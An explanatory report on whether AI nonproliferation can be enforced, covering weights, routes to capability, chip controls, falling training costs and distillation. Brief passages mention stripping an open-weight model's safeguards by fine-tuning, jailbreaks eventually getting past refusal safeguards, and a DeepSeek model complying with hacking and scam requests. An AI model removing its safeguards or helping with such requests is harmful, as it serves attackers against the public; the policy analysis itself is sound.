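# Whether AI nonproliferation can be enforced as capabilities become cheaper and spread

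## What it would take to enforce AI nonproliferation

AI nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, is a policy of limiting dangerous AI capabilities to a small set of holders, such as a few companies or governments. The policy might aim to exclude a rival state, a terrorist group or nearly everyone else. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay that argues against nonproliferation, gives the examples of export controls (rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad), licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on models that anyone can download.

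The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips. The debate over further restrictions intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics of nonproliferation say enforcement is futile because training gets cheaper and files are easy to copy. Supporters answer that the chips and know-how behind the best models remain scarce. Both observations are correct, and their importance depends on whom a control has to stop.

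### Models, weights and access

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

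Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model.

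Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights and run them. Within a day of its release, it displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from the top of a coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, so Anthropic keeps the weights and sells access to the answers. Much of that access is through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. For example, a shop's help-desk program might use an API to forward a question to Claude and display the reply. Because every request reaches the developer's own machines, the developer can log it, refuse it or close the account. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that defends open weights but acknowledges that developers cannot control them after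 release.

### Six ways to get a capability

Someone who lacks a capability that a frontier model has can get it in six ways.

1. Train a model from scratch. This takes data, electricity, engineers and, at the frontier, tens of thousands of chips.
2. Distil an existing model, which means sending it a great many questions and training a new model (the student) on the answers of the old one (the teacher). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in Anthropic's position on open-weights models, writes that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch. In Amodei's view it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.
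3. Download an open-weight model. The new holder needs only the hardware to run it, and can strip out its safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes.
4. Steal the weights of a closed model, by hacking the developer or with an insider's help. Barnett points out that ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on many machines, and that nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.
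5. Rent access through an API. The customer gets the use of the capability without the model, for as long as the developer allows.
6. Hire the people who know how to build it. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. By then, Pilz and colleagues judged, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

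These routes reinforce one another. CNAS, a Washington security policy think tank, reports (2026) that Chinese developers smuggle American-designed chips, use data centres in other countries and distil American models. When one of those developers publishes a model's weights, a group with almost no chips of its own can download them. Closing one route may therefore change little for a party that still has a cheaper one.

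Only training from scratch requires a huge cluster. Barnett therefore concludes that governments should stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because containing it afterwards would mean monitoring every small cluster able to run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists fallbacks in case training goes ahead: tighter security for weights and algorithmic secrets, access for a limited set of users, limits on open release, and models that run only on particular hardware.

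### Why critics expect enforcement to fail

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the knowledge needed to train AI models is already widespread. Many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can afford a frontier training run, so holding them back would take unprecedented international coordination. For everyone else, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. As costs fall, a government that monitors data centres for forbidden training runs has to watch more and smaller sites, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect effective restrictions to need "increasingly draconian measures".

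Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares AI nonproliferation with nuclear nonproliferation. The nuclear effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but governments could enforce it to some degree because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that publicly available models trail the frontier by at most a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and then even API access to capable closed ones, which would give it standing authority over what anyone may release. They ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for each new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They also think the policy is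 brittle, since a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it.

The claim that there is no physical bottleneck is too strong. Training frontier models requires advanced chips, which developers cannot always buy even when they have the money. Amodei argues that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ, but object that they do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation. A gap of a few months is also not evidence of what stricter rules could achieve, because it exists under partial controls, with open release legal and distillation common.

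Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, seems to make the more careful version of the case. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that current defences could not reliably stop them. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore deny access indefinitely.

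A policy can target the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive to reach each year, while a fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern as two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, so more parties can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given sum buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread. They lose that lead on tasks with a performance ceiling, where they have little left to gain and others catch up.

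Toner compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for a small one kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In Toner's view, the computing needed for an AI task shrinks in a similar way, and a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

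Toner instead proposes treating the interval between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. On this view, limited measures that lengthen the buffer are welcome, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models closed for months or years. Chip controls that reduce the number of parties able to build a frontier cluster are also welcome, although they would be useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement. Toner concedes that very fast progress could make the buffer too short to prevent a catastrophe.

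### The case for enforcement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the plan that Toner criticises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their nonproliferation programme has three parts.

Compute security means treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences that name each chip's recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that declared chips were still there, and would verify that old ones had been disposed of. Updated firmware, the low-level software on a chip, could also make smuggled chips harder to use. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the delay of signals to known landmarks, then shut down if it has been moved to a prohibited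 country. It could also require periodic authorisation, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

Information security covers model weights and the research ideas behind them. The paper calls security that could withstand a superpower "implausible", partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies and removing them would drive talent abroad. It instead recommends that companies be able to resist well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to leak weights on principle. It also proposes an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

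The remaining part, which the paper calls AI security, consists of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive skills. According to the paper, some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past such safeguards before one succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips are the right thing to control, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computation that went into a model and its benchmark performance. That supports control of the frontier but does not address Toner's point that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls over time. The safeguards are also limited, because they depend on a developer who wants them and keeps control of the weights. CNAS reports that in tests by a US government centre, one DeepSeek model complied with every request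 for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

### Rival states, terrorists and everyone else

Part of this disagreement comes from people having different targets in mind.

| Aim | What the excluded party has | What it wants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a rival state | Money, engineers, spies and some chips | The best models, and the chips to run many copies | It stays behind |
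| Deny a terrorist group | Little money and few chips | One model good enough for an attack | No group gets it while the attack would still work |
| Delay everyone | Anything from a laptop to a national budget | Whatever frontier models can do | Defences are ready before the capability spreads |

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation measures at terrorists and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter superpowers from pursuing dangerous AI projects. In a Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said that biological capabilities would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but would interest a superpower less.

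Amodei instead worries most about an authoritarian state with better models than America's, and wants to deny it chips and stop large-scale distillation. This danger doesn't depend on whether the state publishes its weights, because the worst model might be one that its army keeps secret. To prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but admits that the tests would need China's participation to be effective. An August 2026 article in Just Security makes a futility argument about rival states too, holding that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

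The usefulness of a six-month lag depends on the aim. It would not keep a bioweapons assistant from terrorists for good, but it would give a software company useful time to fix security holes. Against a rival state, its value depends on how much the leader can do in six months. Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and talk about terrorists because the risk of AI systems escaping human control sounds less respectable. The critics' main argument is much weaker against that more modest aim than against indefinite denial.

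### Four questions for any control

The number of parties that must comply depends on what is restricted. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so a rule about new chips binds few parties. A ban on publishing the weights of a certain kind of model has to bind every developer in the world able to train one, because a single release makes the weights available to everyone. Restrictions on know-how fall somewhere in between. Barnett thinks the number of researchers able to advance the frontier is still fairly small, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would learn only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind those groups.

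Enforcement requires a way to detect violations. Satellites can pick out a large undeclared data centre, and its electricity supply is hard to hide. But a copied model file may leave no trace that an inspector could find, and a few GPUs running a forbidden model look much like GPUs doing any other work.

Enforcement depends partly on how much money, effort and risk evasion involves. A smuggler who needs 50,000 chips risks discovery repeatedly, while a person who wants a banned open-weight model needs only one working download link. The evader's resources also matter, since obstacles that stop a small group may barely hinder a government.

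Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, which limits how long a control can last. At the low end, a training run that takes 100,000 GPUs today would take 10,000 in about two years. At the high end, that drop would take about seven months, so a legal limit on the size of training runs could be out of date before inspectors had learned to apply it. Among enforcement failures, Barnett rates tampering with the equipment that monitors chips as reversible, the scattering of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

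## How the cost of matching an existing model falls

A developer who wants to train a model as good as an existing one needs less money each year, for two reasons. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the computation that the job takes. Let h be the factor by which computation per dollar grows each year, and a the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. Then:

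cost after t years = first cost / (h × a)^t

Suppose the first developer spent $100 million, h is 1.4 and a is 3. The cost then falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, so a follower would pay about $24 million after one year, $5.7 million after two and $1.35 million after three. Recent best estimates are about 1.49 for h and 10 for a, though the estimate for a is much less certain. With those values, the follower would pay about $6.7 million after one year, $450,000 after two and $30,000 after three.

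Anyone enforcing a restriction will want to know when the cost comes within a particular group's budget. Rearranging the formula gives:

years until affordable = ln(first cost / budget) / ln(h × a)

A group with $1 million could afford to repeat the $100 million run after 3.2 years on the first set of numbers and after 1.7 years on the second.

Some older cases are closer to the first set. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. These are declines by factors of about 3.8 and 3.2 a year, including improvements in both hardware and algorithms.

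The formula covers only computation, not salaries, data or failed experiments, and it assumes the follower can get the chips and knows the better methods.

### Computation per dollar

Of the two factors, h is much better known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the combined computing speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

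Longer records give similar rates. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Dividing one trend by the other gives about 41% more speed per dollar each year. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per dollar doubled every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is also 41% a year. These figures all use the speeds on chips' specification sheets, and real training runs may gain less. Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can fetch data, has doubled only about every 3.4 years.

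A small group is more likely to rent chips than to buy them, and rents have risen recently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. A different index, based on transactions, stood at $2.74 an hour by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

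If those two indices are comparable, h for someone renting an H100 was about 0.6 over that year, so hardware made matching a model more expensive. Better algorithms would still have reduced the total cost, by a factor of 1.9 if a = 3 and about 6 if a = 10.

### Algorithms and data

Nobody can observe *a* directly. To estimate it, researchers need to know how much computation went into each of many models, how capable each model is and when it came out. Developers of closed models often keep the amount of computation secret. Capability is also hard to track over several years, because new models soon get nearly everything right on any given test.

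One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them. The line often rests on only a few models, so the result can be absurd. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the method more carefully, combining lines for many levels of capability, weighted by the author's judgement. MIRI is a research nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI development.

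The other method is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit places all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute, F:

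C = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a, the factor by which the required computation falls each year, is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

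That result is fragile because it depends exponentially on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives an a of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. Each family contains only four models.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a different method and gets about 3, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post comparing several estimates. At the low end, Gundlach finds about 1.6 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when the training data and model size stay fixed.

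The table applies these estimates to a $100 million run, with h at 1.49.

| Estimate of a | Source | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | $42 million | $7.4 million | 5.3 years |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | $22 million | $1.1 million | 3.1 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | $11 million | $140,000 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | $6.7 million | $30,000 | 1.7 years |
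| 60 | MIRI | $1.1 million | $140 | 1 year |

The highest rate cannot hold for three years, because training a frontier-level model would then cost only $140. But the last column still fairly represents the uncertainty. A restriction meant to keep a capability from a group with $1 million might last one year or five before the group could train the model itself.

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach's figure excludes improvements in data. MIRI's tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level, which is probably closest to what a follower does. Ho's guess of 10 includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Public data on how much computation those stages use is scarce. Ho gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

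Other problems would remain even with more data. An earlier Epoch AI study, which estimated a at about 3, assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Ho, who co-wrote it, accepts that this is false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

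Even so, a figure of several times a year seems more likely than not, because the methods have different weaknesses and mostly agree on it. Ho adds the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies a value of a between 2 and 5.

A legal limit set in arithmetic operations weakens at the rate a, regardless of chip prices. A limit set in number of chips weakens faster if evaders can get newer, faster chips.

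### Where the savings come from

If training efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter those heavily and add text written for training, some of it by other models. This costs money too. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

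Some of the fall in computing cost comes from shifting spending from computation to data. A follower who has to commission that data will save less than the formula suggests, but one who can collect a stronger model's answers instead avoids much of the expense.

Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, whereas the formula treats a as the same for both. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed modern improvements and measured how much more computation the models needed to predict text equally well. The biggest change they studied was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. At small scale, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient in total. Adding published estimates for the improvements they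 could not test raised the gain to about 76 times. The earlier Epoch AI study had estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

Scale seems to account for much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of training compute gives a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using only 10^16 operations, a tiny run by current standards, the same extrapolation gives a gain of about 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware alone delivered.

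The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and Ho objects to extrapolating from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the consequences for nonproliferation are mixed. The savings were greatest in large models, where the capabilities that governments most want to restrict have mostly appeared. But followers already use transformers, so they cannot gain again by switching from LSTMs. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Past values of a may therefore overstate how quickly today's models will become cheap to match.

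A cap on large training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers need large runs to benefit from algorithmic improvements, and often to discover them, since a method that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

### Why leaders stay ahead as old capabilities spread

The same savings let poorer developers match an old model (the access effect) and let the leaders build a better one (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three groups: developers who spend heavily to push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with little money. The big spenders reach a dangerous capability first. By the time the companies can train a model with that capability, the big spenders have more powerful models. The individuals and academics reach it last. The simple version of their model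 assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that nobody uses a model trained by someone else.

Under those assumptions, the delay depends only on the ratio between the two budgets. A developer with a tenth of the leader's money would match each new model about 18 months later if a is 3, or 10 months later if a is 10. With a thousandth of the money, the delay would be 4.6 or 2.6 years, respectively. The delay stays the same from one generation to the next, even though each capability keeps getting cheaper.

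In practice, leading developers' budgets have grown. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models rises 4.1-fold a year. Allowing for cheaper chips, spending per model grows about 2.8-fold a year. If GPT-4 cost the reported $100 million in 2023, a frontier training run would cost about $2 billion three years later, while matching GPT-4 would by then cost about $1 million if *a* is 3 and $30,000 if *a* is 10. A group with a fixed budget would take four to eight months longer to match each year's new frontier model than it took to match the previous year's.

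Company accounts show the same trend, though they cover experiments and serving customers as well as training. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The computation used in individual training runs grows less steadily. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

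A continuing lead matters more in some contests than others. Pilz and colleagues expect even a small advantage to matter where one side gains only by beating the other, as in securities trading, and military rivalry may be similar. A lead helps against terrorists only if defenders can use it. A company with the best model could find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But a better model may not help defenders find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up a "critical period", which is much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

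Some dangerous capabilities may never have a long critical period, because even the first model is cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A control that relies on frontier training being expensive would do little to stop a group from training such a tool.

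### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known evidence that training has become cheap comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

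The hours cover the training of the final model, including a small amount of post-training. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048-chip cluster. At $30,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate for an H100 in 2023, that many chips would cost about $61 million before networking, buildings and power. The total also depends on the assumed rent, and at the $2.74 an hour that renters were paying for an H100 in October 2026, the same hours would cost $7.6 million.

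Commentators often applied the figure to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, says that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

The $5.6 million figure is believable, though, as the cost of one successful run. V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the computation, which Epoch AI regards as an example of a long-running trend rather than a break from it. GPT-4 came out about 21 months before V3, and with h at 1.49 and a at 3, the cost formula gives a drop from $100 million to around $7 million over that time.

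The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what a final run costs a developer that already has a skilled team, a cluster and a tested recipe, but a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to get that far. A newcomer could skip some of the research by copying what DeepSeek published, but would still need people able to make it work.

V3 also shows why cheaper training need not weaken the leading companies. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations, including a more efficient way to process earlier text, to improve the largest models too. American companies could adopt them and train better models with the computing power they already had. Spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms steadily became more efficient.

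### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether developers with much smaller budgets can make up the difference through efficiency. Methods that help every developer equally leave the gap unchanged, so Ho looks for ones that help the developers with less money more.

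Having less computing power probably doesn't help developers invent better algorithms, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computation. AI companies use most of their computation on experiments, and many of the most important advances, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Scarcity does push developers such as DeepSeek to economise and to take risks that would be too expensive in a larger run.

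Copying other developers' methods is quicker. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10^25. But even a follower who knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep working during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

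Ho tentatively concludes that efficiency gains will probably not close a tenfold gap at the frontier, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. If Ho is right, restricting a rival's computing power can still hold it back from the best models, even as the cost of matching any particular older model falls sharply. Ho thinks distillation is the method that most favours poorer developers, and it could plausibly cut the computation they need several-fold.

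## How a model's answers can train another model

Developers often distil their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model lets a developer with few chips benefit from computation the competitor has already paid for.

Training Chinese models on American models' answers has moved from university experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters based this finding on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Companies have built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team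 can keep the answer and train on it.

### From prompts to a trained student

A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows the usual steps. In the ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues tried to reproduce the o1 models' skill at mathematics (*O1 Replication Journey*, 2024).

They started by choosing prompts. They took a stock of olympiad-level problems and removed any that relied on an image, lacked a labelled answer or asked for a proof. The remaining problems had numerical answers, which a program can check. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get.

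Next, the group collected the teacher's answers. OpenAI's o1 models show customers only a summary of their reasoning, so the group prompted the teacher to expand the summary into full reasoning, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains.

Developers then filter the collected responses. If the right answer is known, they can discard every wrong response. Otherwise, they may have a model score the responses. Alibaba researchers did this in 2025 with material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller Qwen models on it.

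Huang and colleagues trained their student model in two rounds. The first used ordinary solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten at greater length, to prepare the student model for producing long answers. The second used tens of thousands of examples of the teacher model's own reasoning. They tested the student on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, because such recent problems were unlikely to be in its earlier training data.

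### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the loss for an answer of T tokens can be:

loss = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

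pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the student's. The inner sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses this loss with the same model as teacher and student, but gives the teacher extra guidance that the student does not see.

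If the developer has only the teacher's text, the loss becomes:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote. This is the same formula that developers use to train a model on any other text.

Suppose the next word must be "rises" or "falls", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A developer who can see the probabilities gets both numbers at once. The text contains only one word, probably "rises", so a student trained on text would need many samples of the same passage to learn that "falls" should come up one time in ten. With unlimited samples, it would learn the same probabilities as a student trained on the numbers directly.

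Closed models' APIs do not expose the information needed for the strict form of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a developer who distils Claude or GPT through an API is training on text. Open-weight models have no such restriction, because anyone who runs one can read its probabilities. They are also popular sources of training text. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from China's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

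Access to a model's probabilities can save a lot of computation. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes distilling an open model with 8 billion weights, which had taken 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train. Running this teacher over 1.7 trillion tokens to record its probabilities took 1.4 × 10^22 operations, and training a student half its size took another 2.0 × 10^22. The total was about 9% of the computation used to train the teacher. The developers could also reuse the recorded probabilities to train other students.

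In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it token by token. This trains the student to correct its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's text. *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses student-written text to measure the gap between the two models. At each step, it averages log q − log p over the student's 16 most likely tokens, weighted by q, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. This method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

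### Early students copied style

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights, trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

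Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. More data did not help. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed the factual errors.

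Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one factual test, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger base model (one trained on general text but not yet put through the later stages of training) helped far more than adding ChatGPT's answers.

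The study's pessimistic conclusion about broad imitation applies to the conditions of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that their largest dataset was about a thousandth the size of the data used to train the base models. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as in the study's largest dataset, and today's base models are much stronger.

### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

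Later students also had better training data, because their teachers wrote out long chains of reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A student with 3 billion weights solved 0.76% of them before training, 3.43% after training on questions paired with bare answers, and 52% to 55% after training on frontier models' written reasoning.

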